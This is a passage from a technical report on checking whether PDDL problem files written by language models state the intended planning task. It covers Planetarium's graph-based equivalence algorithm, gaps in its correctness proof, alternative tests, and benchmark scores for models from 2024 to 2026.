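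Objects that the model leaves out are harder to detect. The conformance checker verifies that the file declares every object it uses, but not that it declares every object in the description. A file with one hub, one nut and one flat tyre can be a valid task about changing one tyre, even if the person has three to change.

Rosa and colleagues list incomplete or inaccurate initial states among the recurring errors in their experiments. In Planetarium's Gripper tasks, according to the critic, GPT-4.1-mini often had trouble with facts about where each ball is, which balls the robot is carrying and which grippers are free. If the file omits a free gripper, the robot may be unable to pick anything up, and the planner will report failure. If the file lists a gripper as free while it is holding a ball, the planner may use it to pick up a second ball, which the robot could not do.

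No check covers the metric, because a plan can be valid without optimising it. In one of Rosa and colleagues' tasks, a planetary rover has to sample soil at a distant waypoint, send the data to a lander and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini set the recharge counter to zero but left out the `:metric` line for minimising it. The file passed every check, including the critic, and only a manual comparison with the description revealed the omission.

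A household robot that Liu and colleagues tested shows how a missing `:metric` line can lead to a worse plan. The robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can that stood on the way. GPT-4's problem file included distances and a `:metric` line asking for the lowest total cost. The planner had the robot set the bottle down by the can, throw the can away, and then take the bottle to the pantry, for a total cost of 22. When GPT-4 planned the task directly, it had the robot deliver the bottle first and come back for the can, for a total cost of 31. Both plans reach the goal. Without the `:metric` line, a planner that minimises the number of actions would probably have chosen the longer trip, since it avoids putting the bottle down and picking it up again.

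### Why solve rates overstate correctness

A solve rate is the share of files for which the planner finds a plan. Files with syntax errors, unknown predicates or no path to the goal count as failures, but a file that describes a different task from the one intended still counts as solved if that task is solvable. For GPT-4o on Planetarium, the solve rate was 94.4%, but only 24.8% of the files were correct.

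Recent models make few of the errors that a parser or a conformance check can detect. In the 24 runs by Rosa and colleagues, at least 93% of the final files passed the parser, and at least 93% passed the conformance check. Unlike GPT-4 in LLM+P, these models had the domain file in their prompt and could copy the predicate names from it. Most of the remaining errors are in what the facts state. On the Planetarium tasks, all the final files from GPT-4.1-mini without a worked example parsed and conformed to the domain. The planner solved 65% of them, but only 26.7% were equivalent to the reference.

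The solve rate can also leave out correct files. Zuo and colleagues found that a general planner could not solve some of their larger tasks quickly and reliably, so they wrote special planners for Blocks World and Gripper. These work for nearly all valid files but not for some physically impossible states, such as one block resting on two others. And if a person asks for something that can't be done, a file that matches the request has no plan. Still, the correct files left out are probably fewer than the wrong files that have plans, at least on benchmarks where every task has a solution.

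Because some errors are easier to detect than others, researchers probably also have a distorted picture of which errors models make. Liu and colleagues give a missing initial fact as their example of what caused LLM+P's failures, but a file with a missing goal fact would probably have counted as a success and never appeared among them. Their account is therefore weak evidence that models make more mistakes in the initial state than in the goal.

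Goal errors are the hardest to notice because they can go unnoticed during execution too. If the initial state and the domain file are correct, every action in a valid plan will be possible in the real world, even if the goal is wrong. The robot completes the plan without any action failing, and the person notices the error only if they compare the result with what they wanted.

VAL can detect some of these errors if the plan comes from a different file. Rosa and colleagues suggest, as future work, testing whether plans transfer between the generated problem and the reference problem. The intended four-action plan fails against the swapped goal `(on b2 b3)`, because it ends with b3 on b2. It passes against the incomplete goal `(on b3 b2)`, as any plan for the full goal must. In the other direction, a plan generated for that incomplete goal fails against the reference only if the planner happened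 to return the plan that builds one tower. The goal with both `(on b3 b2)` and `(on-table b2)` passes in both directions whenever the planner returns a shortest plan, even though it permits final states that the reference does not allow. Exchanging one plan each way therefore does not establish that two files state the same task.

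## How to decide whether two problem files state the same task

Two problem files state the same task if they start from the same situation and accept the same outcomes, even if their goals are written differently. Planetarium, by Zuo and colleagues, defines this formally and provides an algorithm that compares a generated file with its reference problem. The algorithm relies on handwritten knowledge about each domain, and researchers working on other domains use simpler comparisons that sometimes give wrong results.

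### The definition of equivalence

Take two planning problems with the same transition function $\gamma$, and a one-to-one mapping $f$ from the propositions of the first to those of the second. Write $f(s)$ for the set of propositions that $f$ assigns to the members of $s$. The two problems are equivalent if some such $f$ meets four conditions:

- it turns the states of the first problem into those of the second, $S^2 = \{f(s) : s \in S^1\}$;
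- it turns one initial state into the other, $s_i^2 = f(s_i^1)$;
- it turns one set of goal states into the other, $S_{g^2} = \{f(s) : s \in S_{g^1}\}$;
- it turns the actions of the first problem into those of the second when applied to their preconditions, add lists and delete lists.

The third condition concerns goal states rather than the goal facts $g^1$ and $g^2$, so two files can list different goal facts and still be equivalent, as long as the same states satisfy both lists.

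Because both files use the same domain file, Zuo and colleagues consider only mappings between propositions that come from renaming objects. If b1 becomes x and b2 becomes y, then `(on b1 b2)` has to become `(on x y)`. Three blocks have only six renamings, whereas their 19 propositions could be matched with 19 others in about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ ways, which is too many to try. Renaming objects doesn't affect the actions, because the domain file describes them for objects in general, so only the initial state and the goal need to be compared.

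### The algorithm on the three-block example

The algorithm represents files as graphs. Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired off so that all edges and labels agree.

1. The program builds two scene graphs per file, one for the initial state and one for the goal. Each object has a node, and so does each listed proposition, labelled with its predicate. Edges run from a proposition to its objects. Their labels record the argument's position, which distinguishes `(on b2 b3)` from `(on b3 b2)`, and whether the fact belongs to the initial state or the goal.
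2. It checks for easy cases. If the files have different numbers of objects, or if their initial graphs are not isomorphic, the files are not equivalent. If the complete graphs are already isomorphic with the goals as written, the files are equivalent.
3. Otherwise, it completes both goals. It adds every proposition that is true in all the goal states reachable from the initial state.
4. It joins each initial graph to its completed goal graph at the object nodes, which gives one problem graph per file.
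5. It tests whether the two problem graphs are isomorphic.

Suppose the reference is the file with six goal facts, and a model has written the same initial state with the goal `(on b3 b2)`, `(on-table b2)` and `(on-table b1)`. Step 2 doesn't reject the model's file, because both files have three objects and identical initial graphs, but it doesn't accept the file either, because the reference has 15 nodes (three objects, six initial facts and six goal facts) and the model's file has 12.

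In step 3, the program applies rules about Blocks World. The model's goal puts b1 and b2 on the table and b3 on b2, so every block has a specified position. Under one rule, any block with nothing specified above it must then be clear, which adds `(clear b1)` and `(clear b3)`. Under another, the arm must be empty because there is no block left for it to hold, which adds `(arm-empty)`. The goal now has the same six facts as the reference. The problem graphs match when each block is paired with itself, so the algorithm accepts the file.

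The goal `(on b3 b2)` alone leaves the position of b1 open, so four of the 22 reachable states satisfy it. `(on b3 b2)` is the only fact true in all four, so completion adds nothing. A goal with one fact can't match a goal with six, so the algorithm rejects the file.

| Goal in the file | Reachable goal states | Facts that completion adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(on b3 b2) (on-table b1) (on-table b2)` | 1 | `(clear b1) (clear b3) (arm-empty)` | accepted |
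| `(on b3 b2) (clear b1) (clear b3)` | 1 | `(on-table b1) (on-table b2) (arm-empty)` | accepted |
| `(on b3 b2) (clear b1)` | 2 | `(on-table b2) (arm-empty)` | rejected |
| `(on b3 b2) (on-table b2)` | 3 | none | rejected |
| `(on b3 b2)` | 4 | none | rejected |

In the third row, b1 may be on the table or on b3, but b2 has to be on the table either way, because b1 is clear and b3 is on top of b2. Zuo and colleagues cover this with a rule that a block can't rest on a block of its own tower. The fourth row is the goal that passed every exchange of shortest plans despite being incomplete.

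The comparison is fast. On average it took 12 milliseconds per file on a laptop.

### Why completed goals can be compared fact by fact

Step 5 compares lists of facts, but the definition is about sets of states. A short argument connects them. Let $R$ be the set of states reachable from the initial state. For a goal $g$, let $G(g) = \{s \in R \mid g \subseteq s\}$ be its reachable goal states, and let the completed goal be

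$$c(g) = \bigcap_{s \in G(g)} s,$$

the set of propositions that are true in all of them. Completing a goal does not change which reachable states satisfy it:

- If $s$ satisfies $g$, it is one of the states in the intersection. It therefore contains all of $c(g)$ and satisfies the completed goal as well.
- If $s$ satisfies $c(g)$, it also satisfies $g$, because every state in the intersection contains $g$, and so $g \subseteq c(g)$.

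Hence $G(c(g)) = G(g)$. If two goals $g$ and $g'$ for the same initial state have equal completions, then

$$G(g) = G(c(g)) = G(c(g')) = G(g').$$

Conversely, if $G(g) = G(g')$, the two intersections are taken over the same states, so $c(g) = c(g')$. Two goals therefore have the same completion exactly when the same reachable states satisfy them. This still holds when objects are renamed, because a renaming that maps one initial state to the other also maps the states reachable from the first to those reachable from the second.

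Impossible goals are an exception in practice, because all impossible goals for the same initial state are equivalent under the definition. No reachable state satisfies any of them, so every proposition is trivially true in all of their goal states, and they all have the same completion. A request for b2 on b3 and b3 on b2 would therefore be the same task as a request for b1 on itself. Planetarium avoids this by comparing only files that a planner has solved.

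### Two gaps in the correctness theorem

Zuo and colleagues state a theorem that the algorithm returns "true" if and only if the two files are equivalent under their definition. The proof has a gap, as the three-block example shows.

The proof takes the set of states $S$ to be $2^L$, which contains every set of propositions. Most of these states are physically impossible, such as those in which b2 is on b3 and b3 is on b2. Counting them, the goal with three facts has $2^{19-3} = 65{,}536$ goal states, because the other 16 propositions may each be true or false. The goal with six facts has $2^{19-6} = 8{,}192$, so no one-to-one mapping exists between the two sets of goal states. The two files are therefore not equivalent under this reading of the definition, although the algorithm correctly accepts them.

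At this point, the proof relies on the claim that the added propositions are trivial and therefore, by definition, don't change the planning problem. That is true of the reachable states but not of $2^L$, where a state can contain the three listed facts and lack `(arm-empty)`.

This is easy to repair by taking $S$ to be the set of reachable states, which the definition allows because it only requires $S$ to be a subset of $2^L$. Both goals then have exactly one goal state, and the argument about completed goals supplies the missing step. The theorem still depends on the completion rules finding every implied fact, which the proof assumes without justification.

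The proof that the algorithm accepts all equivalent files also has a gap. It assumes that every suitable mapping of propositions comes from a renaming of objects, but the lemma it cites proves only the converse, that every renaming of objects gives a mapping of propositions. A mapping can also exchange predicates. Planetarium's Floor Tile domain seems to allow this, because its robots can move and paint in all four directions, and `up` and `right` have the same role in those actions. Exchanging the two predicates turns a row of tiles into a column. Taken literally, the definition would make a file with a column of two tiles equivalent to a reference with a row of two.

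For some purposes, it is right to count a row and a column of tiles as the same task. *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (Lequen, Cooper and Maris, 2024) uses a similar definition to find puzzles with the same structure, such as Rubik's cubes with different colours, so that a solution to one can be carried over to the other. But a person who describes a row of tiles does not want a column. Planetarium's algorithm rejects the column because the nodes are labelled with their predicates, so here the algorithm is better than the definition it is supposed to implement.

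### Object names

The algorithm ignores object names, so it can accept a wrong file. Suppose that b1 and b2 are both on the table, and the person asks for b1 on b2, but the model writes `(on b2 b1)`. Swapping the two names leaves the initial state unchanged and turns the wrong goal into the right one. The problem graphs are therefore isomorphic, and the algorithm accepts the file even though the robot will put the wrong block on top.

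This happens whenever the initial state has a symmetry, meaning that some objects can be swapped without changing any initial fact. The three-block example has none, because b1 is alone, b2 is on top and b3 is underneath. But in one of Planetarium's standard starting positions, every block is separately on the table. If the description specifies a tower block by block, a file's goal can stack the blocks in any order and still pass. A simple fix would be to label the object nodes with their names whenever the description uses those names.

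In other tasks, such as "make a tower of height 3", any objects can be used. For these, the algorithm has a special mode that treats the objects in the goal as placeholders. It completes the goals as before, but instead of step 4, it tests separately whether the two initial graphs are isomorphic and whether the two goal graphs are. The objects can therefore be paired differently in the two tests.

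A request to stack all three blocks in one tower from their usual starting position allows six possible orders. The strict mode accepts only the order in the reference, while the placeholder mode accepts all six because their graphs differ only in the names.

The mode has to depend on the type of task, because placeholders would let incorrect files pass in some tasks. In the task of inverting each tower, the initial state and the reference goal both consist of a single block and a tower of two. With placeholders, a file whose goal repeats the initial state would pass, although the robot would have nothing to do. Zuo and colleagues call the inversion and swapping tasks "tied", because the goal depends on where particular objects started.

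Neither mode suits a request that names some objects and leaves others open, such as "make a tower of height 3 with b1 on top". The strict mode would require the two lower blocks to match the reference, and the placeholder mode would accept any block on top.

Some PDDL dialects can also express a free choice by allowing `or` in goals. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (2025) reports experiments in which a language model writes goals for a robot that has a map of its surroundings. The prompt tells the model to use `or` if the instruction doesn't specify which object to use. "Bring one of the boxes" then becomes a choice between four facts, one for each box on the map, and the planner can pick whichever is most convenient. This choice is written in the problem file, whereas Planetarium's placeholders exist only in the scoring.

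### Why completion needs rules for each domain

Completing a goal means finding out what is true in all of its reachable goal states. In general, this is as hard as planning, as a small construction shows. Take any planning task with goal $g$, and add two propositions, `done` and `flag`, both false at the start. Add two actions as well:

- `finish` requires $g$ and makes `done` true;
- `cheat` requires nothing and makes both `done` and `flag` true.

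The goal `(done)` is always reachable because `cheat` is always available. If the original task has a plan, the agent can carry it out and then use `finish`, which makes `done` true and leaves `flag` false, so completing the goal `(done)` does not add `flag`. If the original task has no plan, only `cheat` can make `done` true, and completing the goal adds `flag`. A program that could complete any goal could therefore decide whether any planning task has a solution. So could a program that decides equivalence, because the goals `(done)` and `(and (done) (flag))` are equivalent exactly when the original task is unsolvable.

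Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally assume they are harder than NP-complete problems.

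Planning fits this description because a state takes little memory, but a plan can be exponentially long. Bylander shows how to search for such a plan without storing it. To check whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, a program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half in the same way, with a limit of $N/2$ steps. It stores only about $\log N$ states at a time, but it can take extremely long to run. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

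A complete planner could still find the completed goal in any domain. For each proposition outside the goal, it would look for a plan that reaches the goal with that proposition false. If there were none, the proposition would belong to the completed goal. In the three-block example, the goal has three facts, which leaves 16 propositions to check. A single plan rules out 13 of them because they are false in its final state. The other three are the facts that completion adds, and each requires a proof that no plan reaches the goal with that fact false. Such a proof is trivial with 22 reachable states, but in larger tasks it can require searching an enormous number of states, and a benchmark would need several such proofs for each file.

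Zuo and colleagues wrote completion rules by hand for Blocks World, Gripper and Floor Tile. A particular domain may allow shortcuts even though the general problem is hard. Bylander found that a slightly modified Blocks World is in a class of easy planning problems, because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the target towers from the bottom up.

For Gripper, one rule marks any unmentioned gripper as free if the goal places every ball in a room. The other rules apply only when there is a single room. They place the robot in that room. They also place any ball without a specified position there, if the goal specifies the state of every gripper.

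For Floor Tile, Zuo and colleagues simplified the domain to make completion easier. In the competition version, robots can block one another and can't cross painted tiles, so a goal can constrain where the robots end up. The simplified domain removes these restrictions, so a robot's final position follows from the other facts only if it starts on an isolated tile.

Handwritten rules can be incomplete. Suppose a Gripper task has one ball and two grippers, and the goal is `(carry ball1 gripper1)`. The second gripper must be free, because there is no other ball. The printed rules do not add this fact, since the only rule about free grippers applies only when every ball is in a room. If the reference goal listed the second gripper as free and a generated goal did not, the comparison would count a correct file as wrong. Some of Planetarium's tasks require the robot to pick up all the balls, so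 this can happen if there are more grippers than balls.

Each new domain needs its own rules of this kind, and the number of domains covered hasn't grown much. *PDDLCoder* (August 2026) still described the equivalence test as limited to three classical domains with a fixed domain file. Rosa and colleagues used the test for Blocks World, Gripper and Floor Tile, and used structural match for all other domains.

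The last step of the algorithm is much less difficult. Lequen and colleagues proved that deciding whether two STRIPS problems are identical up to renaming, with their goals compared exactly as written, is as hard as testing whether two graphs are isomorphic. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for either problem, but the best known one is only slightly slower than polynomial. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from goals that are not fully specified.

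### Structural match

Structural match compares the two files as written, without completion. The program by Rosa and colleagues ignores comments and the order of facts. If both files use the same object names, it first compares them without renaming anything. If that fails, it searches for a single renaming that makes the objects, initial facts, goal facts and metric all match.

In one example, the reference file has block a on block b, block c alone on the table, and the goal `(on b c)`. The generated file has y on z, x alone on the table, and the goal `(on z x)`. Renaming y as a, z as b and x as c makes the files identical, so they state the same task.

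The comparison doesn't require knowing what the predicates mean, so it also covers parts of PDDL that Planetarium leaves out. In tasks with numbers, the program compares the numeric starting values. It also checks that any metric measures the same thing in both files and is either minimised in both or maximised in both.

Structural match counts harmless differences against a file, as it does for 16 of the 17 correct goals in the three-block example. Which correct files pass depends on how many facts the reference spells out, since a six-fact goal would also fail against a three-fact reference. On Planetarium's tasks, all 60 final files that Opus 4.7 wrote without a worked example were semantically equivalent to the reference, but 14 of them failed structural match.

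A structural match is stronger evidence, but not conclusive. Like Planetarium's algorithm, it accepts any renaming of objects that makes the files match, so it can wrongly equate different goals when the initial state is symmetric. For example, if two blocks start on the table, the goal `(on b2 b1)` matches `(on b1 b2)`.

The evaluation in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* falls between the two tests. It accepts any goal that is logically equivalent to the reference, however `and` and `or` are arranged. The program checks this by rewriting each goal as a list of alternatives and comparing the lists. But logical equivalence doesn't account for the fact that a block with another block on it can't be clear, so this test would reject the three-fact goal as a translation of the six-fact goal, and vice versa.

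Any comparison can give the wrong result when the reference itself is wrong, as in one of the paper's printed examples. The instruction ends with "bring all of the trashes to mesh place 1833", and there are four pieces of trash, but the reference joins the four facts with `or`, so bringing one piece is enough. Comparing against this reference would mark a model wrong for correctly using `and` and right for repeating the reference's mistake.

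### Text overlap and exact match with expert review

Measures of text overlap, such as the BLEU score used for machine translation, count how many segments two texts have in common. Zuo and colleagues reject them for PDDL because they can't cover the many different ways of writing an equivalent file. They can even rank a wrong file above a correct one. Suppose the reference goal is `(on b3 b2) (on-table b1) (on-table b2)`. Compare two candidates:

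- `(on b3 b1) (on-table b1) (on-table b2)` differs from the reference in one character, and puts b3 on the wrong block.
- `(on b3 b2) (clear b1) (clear b3)` shares only one of three facts with the reference, and states exactly the same task.

Text overlap favours the first.

Exact match, by contrast, hardly ever accepts a wrong file, but it rejects every correct file that is written differently from the reference. This matters most for open-ended requests. In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 instructions such as "Create a stack that contains two blocks" and "Make a stack with a prime number of blocks". With five blocks, a stack of two can be built in 20 ways, and exact match against one reference would reject 19 of them.

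An expert can correct this by reading every file that fails the exact match. The expert can also compare the file with the person's words instead of the reference, which none of the automatic tests can do. But if the expert reads only the failures, a file that repeats a mistake in the reference passes unread. The work also grows with the number of files. Planetarium's test set has nearly 16,000 tasks, so if none of a model's files matched exactly, an expert who spent one minute on each would need more than 260 hours.

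### Running the generated file's plan on the reference problem

The remaining option is to test the plan that a planner finds from the generated files. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, used VAL to check this plan against the reference domain and problem. They did not compare the files directly because there might be more than one way to formalise the same task. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025) uses the same test under the name "semantic accuracy".

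This goes further than having VAL check the plan against the generated file, because a wrong goal in the generated file can now make the plan fail. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, the language model also wrote the domain file and invented its own predicates, which neither Planetarium's algorithm nor structural match can handle. A plan contains only actions and objects, so the test works as long as the prompt gives the model their names.

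When the two files have the same domain, objects and initial state, each plan ends in one particular state, and each reachable state is the end of at least one sequence of actions. The files therefore have the same set of valid plans exactly when they have the same reachable goal states. Equivalence requires the files to agree on every plan, so passing a test that tries only one plan does not prove it.

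It can accept wrong files for several reasons:

- The goal is too weak, but the planner happens to return a plan that does what the person wanted. The goal `(on b3 b2) (on-table b2)` always passes with an optimal planner.
- The goal is too strong. If the person asked only for b3 on b2 and the file also demands b1 on the table, every plan for the file satisfies the request. The file still forbids outcomes that the person would have accepted, and in another situation the extra demand could make the task longer or impossible.
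- The initial state is wrong in a place that the plan doesn't touch, such as a missing `(clear b1)` when b1 never moves.
- The metric is wrong or missing. A plan that wastes fuel is still valid.

Testing a plan from the generated file against the reference problem can also reject correct files. If the request doesn't specify the order of blocks in a tower but the reference does, a plan that builds the tower in another order fails. A plan also fails if the model chose its own object names, because the reference problem doesn't contain objects with those names.

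The cases below compare the three automatic tests. Every row except the fifth uses the initial state of the three-block example. The request is b1 on b2 in the fifth row and the inversion task in every other row except the last.

| Generated file | Correct? | Structural match | Planetarium | Plan on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks renamed x, y and z throughout | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects |
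| Three goal facts instead of six | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Goal `(on b3 b2) (on-table b2)` | no | rejects | rejects | accepts, if the plan is optimal |
| Three goal facts, and `(clear b1)` missing from `:init` | no | rejects | rejects | accepts, if the plan is optimal |
| `(on b2 b1)` for `(on b1 b2)`, both blocks on the table | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| One tower of three, in a different order from the reference | yes | rejects | accepts with placeholders | rejects |

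Planetarium's algorithm makes one mistake in these six cases, structural match makes three, and the plan test makes four. The cases were chosen to show where the tests disagree, so these counts don't measure how often each test is wrong in practice. Only the plan test detects the reversed arguments in the fifth row, because only it keeps the original names. Running it alongside Planetarium's algorithm would catch that error with little extra work, at least for descriptions that name their objects.

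The choice of test can also change how large the gap between solvable and correct files appears. In one of Huang and Zhang's Blocks World experiments, GPT-4o produced 64 solvable sets of files out of 100, and 60 of the resulting plans were valid for the reference files. In Planetarium's evaluation, only about a quarter of the same model's solvable files were equivalent to the reference files. The tasks and prompts differ too much to explain the contrast by the tests alone, but a lenient test on simple, heavily templated descriptions is bound to make the gap look small.

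## What Planetarium measured in 2024 and what newer models score

Zuo and colleagues used their equivalence test to score several language models on Planetarium. GPT-4o wrote solvable files for 94.4% of the test tasks, but correct files for only 24.8%. People still cite these figures as a measure of how well language models translate text into PDDL. The figures need careful interpretation because many of the incorrect files had the same avoidable fault, and two newer models have since scored above 90% on a small selection of Planetarium tasks.

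### The dataset

Planetarium contains 145,918 pairs, each with an English description and a reference problem. Its developers wrote templates for 25 arrangements, such as blocks in towers of equal height. A program combined the templates into 73 tasks and filled them in with different numbers of objects.

Planetarium's tasks come from Blocks World, Gripper and Floor Tile. Zuo and colleagues modified the competition version of Floor Tile. They removed four of its ten predicates, including `left` and `down`, because `right` and `up` are enough to record how the tiles are arranged. They also added two actions, for painting the tile to the left or right of the robot.

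Each description has one part about the initial state and one about the goal. Either part can be explicit or abstract, and the four combinations were almost equally common in an earlier version of the dataset. In Gripper, for example, one abstract goal is to gather all the balls into one room. The explicit version names the room for each ball and adds that both grippers should be free.

The templates don't always produce natural English. The same Gripper task starts with two balls and two grippers, with one gripper holding one ball. In the description, this becomes "1 balls are distributed across the same number of grippers". Some of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from phrasing that a person would be unlikely to use.

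The size of a task is the number of propositions in its reference problem, counting the initial state and the goal. In Blocks World, a complete description of $n$ blocks in $t$ towers with an empty arm takes

$$n + t + 1$$

facts: one for what each block rests on, one for the clear block on top of each tower, and one for the arm. The three-block example has two towers at the start and two at the end, so its size is $6 + 6 = 12$. A task of size 50 has 23 blocks if they form a single tower both times, and 12 blocks if they all lie separately on the table both times.

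Most of the tasks are large by this measure. The earlier version of the dataset, which had 132,037 pairs and no Floor Tile, was made up as follows:

| Propositions in the reference | Blocks World pairs | Gripper pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1,012 | 379 |
| 21–40 | 10,765 | 2,112 |
| 41–60 | 50,793 | 9,412 |
| 61–80 | 26,316 | 25,346 |
| more than 80 | 3,464 | 2,438 |

Larger files are harder to get right because one wrong fact can make the whole file wrong. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each fact right, independently of the others, it would get about 89% of 12-fact files right, but only about 61% of 50-fact files. This is only a rough guide, since real errors are not independent. A model that misunderstands a predicate will misuse it throughout the file. In the earlier version of their paper, Zuo and colleagues say that tasks with many propositions and tasks with abstract descriptions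 are particularly hard.

The test set consists of Blocks World and Gripper arrangements that the training set lacks, plus every Floor Tile task. A model trained on Planetarium is therefore tested on new arrangements and one new domain. In an early experiment, the researchers split the data at random instead, and a small model they trained did extremely well on most tasks, but it had already seen other instances of the same tasks.

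### The original scores

Each model received the description and the domain file, but no worked example. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, and three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 2. They also fine-tuned the Gemma models, training them further on Planetarium's own pairs. Because o1-mini was expensive to run, they tested it on a random sample of 250 tasks per domain.

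| Model | Parseable (%) | Solvable (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 94.4 | 24.8 |
| o1-mini | 88.8 | 87.5 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.5 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 63.8 | 56.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 61.6 | 32.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 66.3 | 34.2 |

These percentages are plain averages of the three domains, whatever the number of tasks in each. The averages hide large differences in the share of correct files:

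| Model, without fine-tuning | Blocks World (%) | Gripper (%) | Floor Tile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| o1-mini | 52.4 | 16.8 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.6 | 0.1 | 6.8 |

GPT-4o scored 24.8% overall, but that average doesn't describe its performance in any of the three domains. It got about two thirds of the Blocks World files right and none of the Gripper files. Its overall score differs from o1-mini's by less than the sampling error of o1-mini's score (about 3 percentage points either way), but the two models had different scores in the individual domains.

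The gap between solvable and correct files is widest in Gripper. GPT-4o's solve rate averaged 94.4% across Blocks World, Floor Tile and Gripper, so even if every file in the first two domains was solvable, at least 83% of its Gripper files must have been too. However, its Gripper files scored zero on the equivalence test.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raised the share of correct files most for the 9B Gemma model, from 0.5% to 32.2%. The smallest model wrote almost no parseable files before fine-tuning, but came within four percentage points of GPT-4o afterwards. The largest model doubled its score and achieved the best result in the experiment, but about half of its solvable files were still incorrect even after training on thousands of reference problems.

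The three fine-tuned models have parse rates at or just under two thirds. That would happen if they wrote parseable PDDL for nearly every Blocks World and Gripper task and almost no Floor Tile task. This is a guess, because the published breakdown by domain covers only the models without fine-tuning, but it fits the training data, which contained no Floor Tile tasks. If the guess is correct, the largest model got about half of the files right in the two domains it was trained on and almost none in the third. Fine-tuning would then be a reasonable choice for a company that always plans in the same domain, but a poor one for a general assistant.

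### An earlier set of figures

The earlier version of the paper gives GPT-4o a higher score for correctness, with 87.6% of its output parseable, 82.2% solvable and 35.1% correct. The figures of 96.1%, 94.4% and 24.8% are from the version that Zuo and colleagues published in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

Most of the drop in correct files probably comes from adding Floor Tile. If the later average covered only Blocks World and Gripper, GPT-4o would score 32.8%, close to the earlier 35.1%. But Floor Tile can't explain the rise in the parse rate, because even a perfect score there would have raised the earlier two-domain average of 87.6% to only 91.7%. Something else must have changed, perhaps the selection of test tasks, the version of GPT-4o or the way the program extracts PDDL from the model's answer.

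The correct share fell while the other two shares rose, and the gap between solvable and correct files grew from 47 to 70 percentage points. These changes mainly reflect which domains the benchmark contains and do not show that GPT-4o got worse at translation.

### Types that the domain file doesn't have

In many of the incorrect files, models without fine-tuning made the avoidable mistake of adding object types, although the domain file in their prompt had none.

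A Gripper task shows the difference. With types, the object list would look like this:

```
(:objects ball1 ball2 - ball
          room1 room2 - room
          gripper1 gripper2 - gripper)
```

Planetarium's domain file uses ordinary facts instead to record what each object is:

```
(:objects ball1 ball2 room1 room2 gripper1 gripper2)
(:init (ball ball1) (ball ball2)
       (room room1) (room room2)
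       (gripper gripper1) (gripper gripper2)
       ...)
```

Zuo and colleagues chart the rise in accuracy when they ignored the types but don't give the exact figure, so readers can't subtract the typing errors from the headline result. Still, the rise was large enough for these errors to account for a good part of the gap between 94.4% and 24.8%.

These errors are much less dangerous than a wrong goal, because a domain-conformance checker can detect an undeclared type without knowing what the person asked for. In Blocks World, a short program could repair the file by deleting the type labels. In Gripper, this works only if the file also contains facts such as `(ball ball1)`, which a model that relies on types might leave out. GPT-4o probably included them in most files, because the actions need them and at least 83% of its Gripper files had a plan that VAL accepted.

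The 70-point gap includes files with an unnecessary label as well as files with an incorrect initial state or goal, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks in which a robot would carry out the wrong plan.

Zuo and colleagues think the models may have done worse in Gripper than in Blocks World because they recall domains from training data, and Gripper appears with types more often. They also suggest that Floor Tile is hard because it is a less common example. This is plausible, but three domains are too few to test it, and Floor Tile differs from the others in other ways too. The benchmark changed its predicates, so a model that recalled the competition version perfectly would still write the wrong facts. The model also has to turn a grid into neighbour relations between individual tiles. An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same model the original and the simplified domain,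 or by renaming the predicates so that it has nothing to recall.

### Wrong goals and wrong initial states

After files with typing errors are excluded, neither Planetarium's published scores nor the 2026 experiments by Rosa and colleagues show how many of the remaining files have a wrong goal and how many have a wrong initial state.

Zuo and colleagues could easily have produced it, since their algorithm compares the initial states before the goals. Rosa and colleagues came closer to producing it. In their pipeline, a language model criticises each file and labels every problem it finds as belonging to the objects, the initial state, the goal or something else. But they summarise these labels in words, naming incomplete initial states as one of four recurring kinds of error, and do not publish how often each occurred. The labels would also be unreliable as data, because the model's overall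 verdict agreed with a human reader's on only 13 of 24 files.

### The 2026 rerun

Rosa and colleagues tested three newer models on Planetarium tasks: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each run covered up to 60 tasks from the benchmark's three domains, with either no worked example or one from the same domain. A model could revise its file up to twice if the pipeline's checks, which don't use the reference problem, found a fault.

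The table gives the number of files that were semantically equivalent to the reference, calculated from the published rates. Rosa and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the 95% intervals here were calculated from these counts using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

| Model | Worked example | First attempt | 95% interval | Final file | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
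| GPT-4.1-mini | no | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 11–30% | 16 of 60 (26.7%) | 17–39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | 24 of 60 (40.0%) | 29–53% | 25 of 60 (41.7%) | 30–54% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 55 of 59 (93.2%) | 84–97% | 55 of 59 (93.2%) | 84–97% |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | 56 of 58 (96.6%) | 88–99% | 57 of 58 (98.3%) | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.7 | no | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 89–99% | 60 of 60 (100%) | 94–100% |
| Opus 4.7 | yes | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 91–100% | 60 of 60 (100%) | 94–100% |

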